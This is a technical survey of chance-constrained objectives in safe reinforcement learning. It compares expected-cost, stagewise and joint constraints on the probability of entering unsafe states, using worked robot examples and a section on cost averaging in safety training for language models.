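# Chance-constrained objectives for safe policies: bounding or minimising the probability of ever entering an unsafe state

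## Unsafe states, policies and the kinds of safety constraint

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Engineers use chance constraints when uncertainty makes a guarantee impossible or too expensive, as in running a power grid on wind and solar power or steering a lorry between human drivers. The idea is simple for a single decision. It is harder to apply to an agent that acts step by step, because something can go wrong at every step and the designer has to decide which event the probability refers to. The designer may limit the average amount of harm in a run, the chance of harm at each step, or the chance of harm at any point in the run. A more cautious designer may minimise that last chance and use performance only to choose among the options that achieve the minimum. These requirements sound similar but can lead to quite different behaviour.

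Control theorists usually start from a known mathematical model of a system and compute a controller for it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, often have no such model. Both groups describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP).

### The decision process

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At time step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, a description of everything relevant about its situation, and takes an action $a_t$. The next state $s_{t+1}$ then occurs with the transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the step went. The process is called "Markov" because the transition probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

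For example, a warehouse robot at a junction can take one of three routes to deliver a parcel to a loading dock. The long aisle and the side aisle are both safe, and earn rewards of 5 and 4 respectively. The short cut runs past an open pit. With probability 0.98 the robot reaches the dock and earns 10, and with probability 0.02 it falls into the pit and earns 0, so the expected reward is $0.98 \times 10 = 9.8$. If each trip counts as one time step, there are three states (junction, dock, pit) and three actions at the junction.

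*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a practical counterpart to this example. An automated warehouse vehicle must, with at least a set probability, reach its dock without hitting a worker, while using as little battery charge as possible. The requirement includes reaching the dock because the vehicle could otherwise stay safe by never moving. For the robot at the junction, avoiding the pit is equivalent to reaching the dock, since every route ends either at the dock or in the pit.

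A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic (always take the long aisle) or stochastic (toss a coin to choose between two routes). Most textbook policies depend only on the current state. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) calls these "Markov policies" and also allows policies that depend on the whole history of states and actions. The history matters when a constraint covers the whole run, because what the agent should do now may depend on whether it has already entered an unsafe state.

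Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H$. Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory,

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come late. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives after five steps adds only about 5.9. Because chance enters at every step, the same policy can produce many trajectories, and what an agent ordinarily maximises is the expected return $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$, the average over all of them. The robot's single step involves no discounting, so $J$ is 5, 4 and 9.8 for the three routes.

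### Unsafe states and the unsafe probability

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. For the robot, $U$ contains only the pit. The quantity at the centre of the subject is the unsafe probability of a policy, the probability that its trajectory enters $U$ at least once within the horizon:

$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \in \{0, 1, \dots, H\}\big).$$

It equals 0 for the two aisles and 0.02 for the short cut.

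The probability of entering an unsafe state means little unless the time horizon is stated. If the robot has a 0.02 chance of falling each time it takes the short cut, its chance of falling at least once in fifty independent trips is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 0.64, although the risk per trip has not changed.

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) discounts the running cost but not the probability of a violation, although this mismatch makes the mathematics harder. Discounting the probability too would give a crash next month less weight than a crash today. That may be acceptable for money, but the result would no longer be the probability of a crash.

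What belongs in $U$ is the designer's decision, and much of the literature takes it as settled. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* is typical: *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) starts from the assumption that the unsafe states are known. A harder question is whether the agent can come back from them. Schmid and colleagues contrast a building that warms to 26 °C in summer when the target is 23 °C with an airliner that crashes. The building cools down again and nobody worries much. After the crash, the fuel the airline saved on that flight is beside the point. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (2026) allows for the recoverable kind, with the examples of a robot that strays briefly into an unsafe region and a patient with an adverse but reversible reaction.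 The definition of $\rho$ covers both cases, since it counts a first entry and ignores whatever follows. (To compute $\rho$, the usual device is to treat unsafe states as absorbing, meaning that the agent never leaves them.)

### Four safety requirements

**The expected-cost constraint.** Give every state a safety cost $c(s) \ge 0$ and put a limit $d$ on the average total:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c(s_t)\Big] \le d .$$

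An MDP with constraints of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The cost can stand for wear, lost battery charge, near misses or anything else that adds up. With $c(s) = 1$ inside $U$ and 0 elsewhere, the left-hand side is the expected number of time steps the agent spends in an unsafe state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to the fact that safety costs add up along a trajectory just as rewards do. With equal discounting, a weighted sum of the two is therefore another reward function, and the standard algorithms still apply.

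**The stagewise chance constraint.** Here the designer limits the probability of being unsafe at each time step, taken separately:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in U) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } t = 0, 1, \dots, H .$$

This is $H+1$ constraints with the same bound $\delta$. Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) call this form "stage-based" in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, which deals with heavy lorries that have to merge and cross junctions among human drivers. Cordiano and colleagues use "stagewise" for a different constraint, which bounds the probability that the next state is unsafe given the agent's current state, or $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_{t+1} \in U \mid s_t) \le \delta$. A policy can satisfy the first constraint and badly violate the second. Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance of ending up on a slippery ledge, and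 from the ledge it falls half the time. The probability of a fall at that step is 0.005 when calculated from the start, which meets a bound of 0.01, but 0.5 when calculated from the ledge, which does not. In what follows, "stagewise" always means the first version, with the probability taken from the start of the trajectory.

**The joint chance constraint.** One bound now covers the whole trajectory:

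$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi) \le \delta .$$

Control theorists often write the joint constraint as a probability of at least $\alpha = 1 - \delta$ that all the states $s_0, \dots, s_H$ are safe. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, consider this form generally more meaningful than the stagewise one for any task that ends. They explain that the stagewise form is still used because, for a controller that runs forever, the probability of never leaving the safe set is zero under mild assumptions, so a bound on it would be useless. Those assumptions have exceptions: Cordiano and colleagues work with an infinite horizon throughout, and show that a joint bound can still be met when the system settles down quickly enough for first violations to die away.

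**Minimising the unsafe probability.** The last requirement has no $\delta$ in it:

$$\min_\pi \rho(\pi) .$$

This objective does not account for reward, and several policies may tie for the lowest value. The bi-level objective breaks the tie by reward. If $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of policies that attain the minimum, the agent solves $\max J(\pi)$ over $\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}$. *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this two-stage problem MaxSafe and motivates it by the many real-world applications in which safety comes first.

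### What the robot may do

Consider policies that commit to one route, and charge a safety cost of 1 for ending in the pit. The short cut then has an expected cost of 0.02, a probability of 0.02 of being unsafe after the one step, and an unsafe probability of 0.02. The aisles score zero on all three. (The three figures agree only because the trip is a single step. On longer trajectories they generally come apart.)

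With a bound of 0.05, each of the three constraints permits all three routes, and the robot takes the short cut because it has the highest expected return, 9.8. With a bound of 0.01, each constraint permits only the long aisle and the side aisle. Minimising the unsafe probability permits the same two aisles without requiring a bound, and the reward stage of the bi-level objective then selects the long aisle, whose expected return is 5 rather than 4. The side aisle is never the best choice under any requirement that includes reward, but it is included to show that minimising the unsafe probability can leave the robot with more than one route to choose from.

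### Where the definitions come from

Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the first chance constraint to a 1958 paper by Charnes and colleagues. They cite Miller and Wagner (1965) for joint chance constraints, in which several conditions must all hold together with one overall probability. Individual chance constraints give each condition its own probability. In the general theory, the conditions need not refer to moments in time. When condition $t$ is "the agent is safe at step $t$", the individual constraints are called stagewise constraints, and the joint constraint is still called joint.

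CMDPs come from a separate line of work. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified treatment of a single controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others. The typical quantities were delays, losses and throughput. It is natural to limit the average total of such quantities, and there is no need to know the probability that a delay ever occurs. Safety researchers later adopted the framework and kept its use of averages. For example, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy safe if it satisfies the cumulative cost constraints of the CMDP.

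The idea that risk is the probability of entering a bad state came into reinforcement learning with Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, who wrote of "fatal states". The fuller account is by Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They call the bad states error states, collect them in a set $\Phi$, and define the risk of a policy from a starting state $x$ as

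$$\rho^\pi(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(\exists i : x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x\big),$$

which is the unsafe probability with the starting state made explicit and no fixed limit on the number of steps. Their problem is to maximise the expected return while this risk stays at or below a threshold $\omega$ from every starting state of interest. That is a joint chance constraint, even though they set it up as a CMDP.

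This was an unusual meaning of "risk" at the time, when most risk-sensitive methods considered how much the return varies or how bad its worst outcomes are. Geibel and Wysotzki found that neither reflects how dangerous a policy is. In their grid world, a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal. In the warehouse, a fourth route that led straight into the pit would have an unsafe probability of 1 but no variance, because it would return 0 every time.

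Geibel and Wysotzki also considered a large negative reward for entering an error state, but objected that the designer still does not know how large the remaining risk is. The robot example supports their objection. With a penalty of $K$ for falling into the pit, the short cut is worth $9.8 - 0.02K$, which is better than the long aisle for any $K$ below 240. A designer who picked 200, thinking that twenty times the best reward must be enough, would get a robot that takes the short cut on every trip. They also had a moral objection. In a chemical plant that can explode, the return represents the plant's yield, and it seemed wrong to them to express lost lives in the same units.

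Their own algorithm does combine return and risk, but it searches for the weight between them instead of fixing it in advance. It learns a policy that maximises $\xi V - \rho$, where $V$ is the expected return and $\rho$ is the risk, and raises $\xi$ until the risk passes $\omega$. For the robot, the long aisle scores $5\xi$ and the short cut $9.8\xi - 0.02$, so the preferred route changes at $\xi = 1/240$. With $\omega = 0.01$, the search stops there and keeps the long aisle. Geibel and Wysotzki described the method as a heuristic and gave no general guarantee that it converges for continuous states. It did work on a tank that feeds a distillation column and has random inflows, where the level and the concentrations had to stay within set intervals with a given probability. An earlier solution to that problem assumed linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, which their method does not require.

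Seven years later, García and Fernández (2012) adopted this definition almost unchanged in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, and spelled out that an error state ends the episode with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it.

Geibel and Wysotzki pointed to a variant of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, that finds policies that minimise this risk. They did not pursue it because they thought people are generally not interested in such policies and would rather state how much risk they accept. Fan and colleagues start from the opposite view.

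## How bounding a probability differs from bounding an expected cost

Geibel and Wysotzki bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and Fan and colleagues minimise it. Most safe reinforcement learning algorithms instead limit an expected cost, such as the average number of unsafe steps in a run. A tight enough cost limit guarantees that the probability is low, but it also excludes policies that were already safe enough. A loose limit may guarantee nothing about the probability.

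### Unsafe runs and unsafe steps

Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a trajectory:

$$N = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{1}(s_t \in U),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A trajectory that stays safe has $N = 0$, and every other trajectory has $N \ge 1$. So the indicator of "at least one unsafe step" is never larger than $N$ itself, and averaging both over all trajectories gives

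$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{P}_\pi(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[N].$$

The two sides are equal only when (outside a set of trajectories with probability zero) no trajectory has more than one unsafe step. The size of the gap is easy to read off from

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] = \rho(\pi) \times \mathbb{E}_\pi[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

The expected number of unsafe steps is the probability of ever entering an unsafe state multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that enter one, so the two factors cannot be recovered from the expected number alone.

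Suppose the warehouse robot's route passes a staff walkway, and every time step on the walkway counts as unsafe. Policy A never enters the walkway. Policy B enters it in 1 per cent of runs and gets stuck there for ten steps. Policy C enters it in 5 per cent of runs and stays for one step.

| Policy | Unsafe probability | Unsafe steps per entry | Expected count | Meets a cost limit of 0.06? | Meets a chance limit of 0.02? |
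|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | none | 0 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | no | yes |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | yes | no |

The cost limit excludes B and the chance limit excludes C. Which limit is right depends on the harm the robot might do on the walkway. If the danger is that the robot hits someone as it drives in, B is better, because it drives in a fifth as often. If the problem is that people have to wait while the robot blocks their way, C is better, because it blocks the walkway for half as long on average.

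With a cost limit of 1 or more, the constraint does not bound the unsafe probability. A robot that spends exactly one step on the walkway in every run has an expected count of 1 and an unsafe probability of 1. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to expected-cost constraints because they allow every trajectory to contain a violation, as long as the total amount stays within the limit.

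### Guaranteeing a chance limit with a cost limit

The inequality also suggests a remedy. If the designer sets the cost limit equal to $\delta$, then $\rho(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[N] \le \delta$, and any policy that meets the cost limit also meets the joint chance constraint. Textbooks usually reach the same result through Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

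$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\bigcup_{t=0}^{H} \{s_t \in U\}\Big) \le \sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in U) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[N].$$

The inequality holds even if the events are not independent. This matters because an agent that is unsafe at one step is often unsafe at the next. Wachi and colleagues trace this use of the inequality to 2015 work by Ono and others on robots for space exploration.

In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to agents that do not know their transition probabilities. They wanted the whole trajectory to stay safe with probability at least $1 - \delta$. An agent can estimate that probability by trying a policy out, but they saw no straightforward way to work out how to change the policy to raise it. So they instead constrained the probability of being safe at each time step, averaged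 over all time steps.

At the same threshold, the replacement would be far too weak. An average of 0.99 over 101 steps allows 1.01 unsafe steps per run on average, so every run could be unsafe. Paternain and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to $1 - \delta/(H+1)$, which allows at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per run on average, and proved that any policy that meets it satisfies the original joint requirement.

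Discounting makes the budget smaller, because it makes late violations look cheap. Suppose a policy runs forever and satisfies

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in U) \le \delta \gamma^T ,$$

where $T$ is the last step that the guarantee has to cover. Dropping the terms after $T$ can only reduce the left-hand side. Each remaining weight $\gamma^t$ is at least $\gamma^T$, so

$$\gamma^T \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in U) \le \delta \gamma^T .$$

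Dividing by $\gamma^T$ and applying Boole's inequality shows that the probability of an unsafe state by step $T$ is at most $\delta$.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $T = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is about 0.366 and the budget is about 0.0037. A budget of 0.01, without this correction, would allow a policy that is unsafe at step 100 with probability 0.027, because an unsafe step that late counts for only 0.366. The budget shrinks quickly as the horizon grows, to about 0.000066 for 500 steps, and no positive budget of this form covers an unlimited run.

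Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analysed finite runs in which the designer divides $\delta$ equally among the steps and then discounts both the costs and the allowance. This weakens the guarantee. For the numbers above, their formula bounds the unsafe probability at about 0.017 instead of 0.01. To restore the 0.01 bound, the designer must tighten the allowance until the total budget is again $\delta\gamma^T$.

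### What the guarantee costs in performance

Boole's inequality is conservative because it counts the same bad run once for every unsafe step in it. Under a chance limit of 0.02, Policy B is acceptable with room to spare. Under a cost limit of 0.02, which is what the guarantee requires, it fails by a factor of five, and it would have to enter the walkway in only 0.2 per cent of runs to qualify. The extreme case is an agent that goes wrong at the start and never recovers. Over 101 steps with $\delta = 0.01$, the cost limit then demands an unsafe probability of about one in ten thousand, a hundred times stricter than the designer asked for. For an agent that only ever makes one-step visits, and at most one per run, the guarantee costs nothing. (Charging only for the first entry would remove the gap altogether, and treating unsafe states as absorbing makes that possible.)

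How much return does the stricter limit give up? Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the loss. Write $J_{\text{count}}$ for the best expected return subject to $\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] \le \delta$, and $J_{\text{chance}}$ for the best subject to $\rho(\pi) \le \delta$. Then

$$J_{\text{count}} \le J_{\text{chance}} \le J_{\text{count}} + \lambda \, \delta \, \frac{H}{H+1} .$$

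Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the cost constraint, roughly the rate at which the best return rises as the designer relaxes the required fraction of safe steps. The left inequality holds because every policy that meets the cost limit also meets the chance limit. For the right inequality, the probability of being unsafe at any single step is at most $\rho$, so a policy with $\rho \le \delta$ spends at most a fraction $\delta$ of its steps in unsafe states on average. The cost limit allows a fraction $\delta/(H+1)$, so relaxing it by $\delta H/(H+1)$ would admit every policy that meets the chance limit, and would raise the best return by at most $\lambda \delta H/(H+1)$.

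The result assumes that the learner can represent any policy. When safety is hard to achieve, which is when the bound would be most useful, $\lambda$ is large and the bound is loose.

The experiments are consistent with the theorem, though they measure something slightly different. In a simulated moon landing, Chen and colleagues required the lander to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout, with a target of 95 per cent safe landings. Over ten training runs with 200 test landings each, a learner with no constraint landed safely 84.3 per cent of the time and a learner with a cost constraint 89.0 per cent. Two versions of their chance-constrained method reached 93.3 and 95.3 per cent. In a driving task from the Safety Gym benchmark, the better version achieved a return of 14.62 with 99.1 per cent safety, compared with 7.85 and 89.4 per cent for the learner with a cost constraint.

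But a policy that met the tight cost limit would have been safe at least 95 per cent of the time. The cost-constrained learners were safe much less often, so the comparison reflects how well each learner trained more than how conservative the cost limit is.

Chen and Paternain's later experiments have the same problem, and they also show why people keep using expected costs. They trained simulated balls and cars on six tasks, with 200 steps per run and a target safe fraction of 0.95. The cost-constrained learners finished with safe fractions between 0.56 and 0.89. Learners that used the joint chance constraint directly were safer, with fractions between 0.61 and 0.97, but often lost most of the return. On one task, where the ball had to run down an avenue without crossing its edges or speeding, the cost constraint gave a return of 374 and the chance constraint a return of 3, with almost the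 same safety. Chen and Paternain attribute this to noise, because whether an entire run stays safe depends on every action in it, and so estimates of how to improve the policy vary widely from one run to the next.

Their compromise rewards the agent for each window of consecutive safe steps. A one-step window gives the cost constraint, and a window as long as the run gives the joint chance constraint. On the avenue task, six-step windows gave a return of 380 and a safe fraction of 0.87. They gave a higher return than either extreme on five of the six tasks, but none of the six-step learners reached a safe fraction of 0.95.

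For the same $\delta$, the six-step constraint is harder to meet than the plain count, because a single unsafe step in the middle of a run makes six overlapping windows unsafe. Chen and Paternain's description of the window as a midpoint between the two constraints is therefore not quite right about strictness. The improvement more likely comes from a better learning signal. Whatever the window length, their algorithm adjusts the weight on safety according to how often whole runs are safe.

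### Limiting the total cost with high probability

Some authors use "chance constraint" for a different requirement, which sits between the expected cost and the unsafe probability. It sets a threshold $d$ for the total cost of a run and limits the probability of exceeding it:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) \le d\Big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

Suppose each step on the walkway has a cost of 1, with no discounting, and the threshold is five steps. Policy B exceeds the threshold with probability 0.01 and Policy C never does, so with $\delta = 0.005$ the constraint excludes B and admits C, although C enters the walkway five times as often. If the threshold is less than one step, a single visit exceeds it, and the requirement becomes the joint chance constraint again.

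The requirement makes sense for something like a power line, which can take some overload but not too much. It is awkward to compute, because how much more cost the agent can incur depends on the cost so far, which the current state does not record. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, therefore track the remaining budget $b$. The budget starts at $d$, less a small allowance for costs in the far future, and each step subtracts its discounted cost. To keep the number of possible budgets finite, Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each subtracted cost up, so that rounding errors only make the calculation more cautious.

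For a given policy, let $q_h(s, b)$ be the probability that the budget runs out by the final step $H$ when the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ with $b$ left. At the final step this is 1 if the budget is already negative and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

$$q_h(s, b) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, q_{h+1}\big(s',\, b - w_h(s, a)\big),$$

where $a$ is the action the policy takes and $w_h$ is the rounded charge for it. (An agent that has run out stays in that condition.) Working backwards from the last step gives the violation probability at the start. Wachi and colleagues describe a similar remaining-budget variable, which turns a limit on the total cost into a limit at each step.

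When the transition probabilities are unknown, Lu and Yi estimate them from samples, build a confidence set around each estimate, and use the worst probabilities in the set at every step of the backward calculation. This gives an upper bound on the violation probability, which is the "certificate" in the paper's title. Because each confidence set concerns one state and one action, the designer can use the same samples to check any policy in the class, including one chosen after looking at the data. Testing policies one at a time would require fresh samples for each.

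With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the number of samples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$|S||A| \left( \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\, m^2} \right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return and $m$ is a safety margin. The returned policy has to satisfy the true constraint, but Lu and Yi compare its return only with policies that satisfy the rounded constraint with at least $m$ to spare. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. The part with $\varepsilon$ is what an ordinary MDP already requires, so the chance constraint adds only the cost of checking policies near the limit. The theorem assumes that each action has a small number of possible outcomes, and that some solver can find the best certified policy. Finding that policy may take very long.

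Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power network with 14 nodes and one battery, which the agent could charge, discharge or leave idle. The probability that the line-overload cost exceeded a threshold $d$ had to stay below $\delta = 0.15$. For comparison, they used a limit on the expected cost that guarantees the same bound on the probability. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative cost exceeds $d$ is at most its mean divided by $d$, so a mean of at most $\delta d$, here 0.045, is enough.

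With 5,000 samples for each state and action, their method found the best chance-constrained policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. The expected-cost version returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with perfect knowledge of the network, its best return was 4.455, about 0.2 per cent lower, because the cost limit excluded policies that met the chance constraint. On this network, at least, the main drawback of the cost limit was the amount of data needed to certify any policy.

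### Safety compensation in language models

Chatbots provide a more troubling example. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and a trajectory is a complete response. One common method uses one learned model to score a response's helpfulness and another to assign it a safety cost $C$, which is positive for a harmful response and zero or negative for a safe one. The training objective is to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average of $C$ at or below zero.

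*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) calls the weakness of this constraint "safety compensation". Suppose a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint, yet the second answer is harmful. Making a harmless answer even more harmless can therefore offset a harmful one. A count of unsafe steps cannot fail in quite this way, because it is never negative.

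Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that safe answers count as zero. In the example the average becomes 2.5, and the constraint fails as it should. The average of $\max(C,0)$ can be zero only if harmful responses have probability zero, so in principle requiring a zero average is stricter than any chance constraint with a positive $\delta$. In practice the algorithm trains on helpfulness alone for the safe responses in each batch and adds a penalty for the unsafe ones. The penalty's weight grows while violations continue, but only up to a cap, so the penalty doesn't force violations to zero.

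In one experiment, Peng and colleagues began with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They then compared RePO with two methods that use the average constraint, SafeRLHF and SACPO, on two small language models.

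| Model | Method | Average cost | Safe responses (cost model) | Safe responses (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
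| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The clearest example is SafeRLHF on Llama3.2-3B, whose average cost of −6.92 is well within the limit even though 23 per cent of its responses are unsafe. SACPO on the same model fails to meet even the average limit, so it is not evidence of safe responses offsetting unsafe ones. RePO's extra safety did not make it less helpful on Alpaca-7B, where its helpfulness score rose by 1.01 while SafeRLHF's fell by 0.71.

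The cost model's percentages probably overstate safety, because the same model supplied the training signal. GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe, though on a largely different set of prompts.

### When an expected cost is the better choice

Expected costs have one great mathematical advantage. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ during a run. The expected total cost is then

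$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a),$$

which is linear in these visit frequencies, and so is the expected return. If the transition probabilities are known, finding the best policy is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves at very large scale. The unsafe probability is not a function of the same frequencies. An expected count of 0.1 on the walkway might belong to Policy B, or to a policy that enters in 10 per cent of runs and leaves after one step.

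Linearity also helps when the agent has to learn. Paternain and colleagues proved that if some policy keeps the cost strictly below its limit, there is a fixed weight on safety for which the best value of the weighted sum equals the best value under the constraint. Their algorithm searches for that weight. They tested it in a simulated room where the agent had to avoid each of five obstacles with probability 0.999. The algorithm found weights between 1.13 and 2.84, with the highest for an obstacle close to the goal. When they used the smallest weight for all five obstacles, the agent fell short of the required safety, and when they used the largest for all five, it earned less reward.

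For some harms, the expected cost is the right quantity to limit. Battery wear and noise add up, so a designer who cares about the total should limit that. Expected cost also suits harms that the agent can undo. In the overheated building that Schmid and colleagues describe, ten hours at 26 °C are worse than ten minutes, but both count as one unsafe run. A bound on the probability of an unsafe run therefore gives the controller no reason to cool the building once it has overheated.

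Even designers who care about the probability may train on a cost. Mestres and colleagues extended their theory to cover the joint chance constraint directly, but learning tended to stall when they used this constraint to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. They suspect the signal was too sparse, since each run yields only a yes or no. They switched to a discounted cost that is slightly negative in safe states and more negative farther from danger, and then measured the fraction of runs with at least one violation. On walking, squatting and crawling tasks, the humanoid broke its limits much less often than with a standard algorithm trained on the same reward. The experiments used fewer test runs per update than the theorems require, so the evidence that these policies are safe comes from the measured fraction rather than the theorems.

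## Treating unsafe states as absorbing and computing the unsafe probability

The last state of a run does not show whether the run was safe. The warehouse robot can end two runs parked at the same dock even if it crossed the staff walkway in only one of them.

This is a problem for dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP. The method works backwards from the last step and gives each state a value, the best result the agent can still get from there. That only works if the current state contains everything relevant about the past. In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues show where it breaks down for a joint chance constraint. The indicator of a safe run is a product over all steps,

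$$\prod_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{1}(s_t \notin U),$$

so its value at the end depends on every earlier state. The best next action depends on the past too, since a robot that has already crossed the walkway loses nothing by crossing it again.

### Recording a past violation

Schmid and colleagues repair this by adding one binary variable to the state. The flag $b_t$ starts at 1 if the first state is safe, and then follows

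$$b_{t+1} = b_t \cdot \mathbb{1}(s_{t+1} \notin U).$$

Once the flag $b_t$ drops to 0, it stays there. The pair $(s_t, b_t)$ contains all the history needed to evaluate the constraint, and the unsafe probability is $\rho(\pi) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[b_H]$. Adding the flag at most doubles the number of states, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. The flag does not change how the robot moves, so after a violation the robot keeps driving, earning reward and using its battery.

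The other repair is to make unsafe states absorbing, so that an agent that enters one never leaves. A run that was ever unsafe is then still unsafe at its last step, so $\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_H \in U)$. Schmid and colleagues (2026) use a single absorbing state for all failures, and fall back on the flag when the real unsafe states are not absorbing.

Making unsafe states absorbing leaves every policy's unsafe probability unchanged, because the original and altered processes are identical up to the first unsafe state and $\rho$ does not depend on what happens later. Absorption is therefore always valid for computing risk, even when the real system can recover, as when an overheated building soon cools down. But it can change the expected return a great deal, so it may be a poor model of the return the agent receives.

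### Charging for the first entry only

Making unsafe states absorbing is not enough to turn the unsafe probability into an expected cost. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in the pit and falls in at step 3 of a 100-step run, its total cost is 98, not 1.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng solve this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* by splitting the unsafe set into two states. An agent that leaves the safe states first arrives at an entry state $s_\triangleright$. Whatever it does there, it moves on to a sink $s_\circ$ and stays for good. The cost is 1 in $s_\triangleright$ and 0 everywhere else. Since a run can pass through $s_\triangleright$ only once, its total cost is 1 if the run was unsafe and 0 if it was not. The average of such a variable is the probability that it equals 1:

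$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c(s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_\triangleright \text{ occurs by step } H) = \rho(\pi).$$

The joint chance constraint $\rho(\pi) \le \delta$ is now an ordinary CMDP constraint with the cost limit $d = \delta$. Boole's inequality becomes an equality, because no run contains more than one charged step. For Policy B, which gets stuck on the walkway, the expected cost falls from 0.10 to 0.01. Policy C's stays at 0.05. A cost limit of 0.02 therefore admits B and excludes C, exactly as the chance limit did. Linear programming works again too, since $\rho$ is the expected number of visits to $s_\triangleright$. (With a fixed horizon, the time step has to be part of the state.)

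Geibel and Wysotzki had used nearly the same construction in 2005. They added a state after the error states and assigned a cost of 1 to moving into it, so that a run that starts in an error state also has a total cost of 1.

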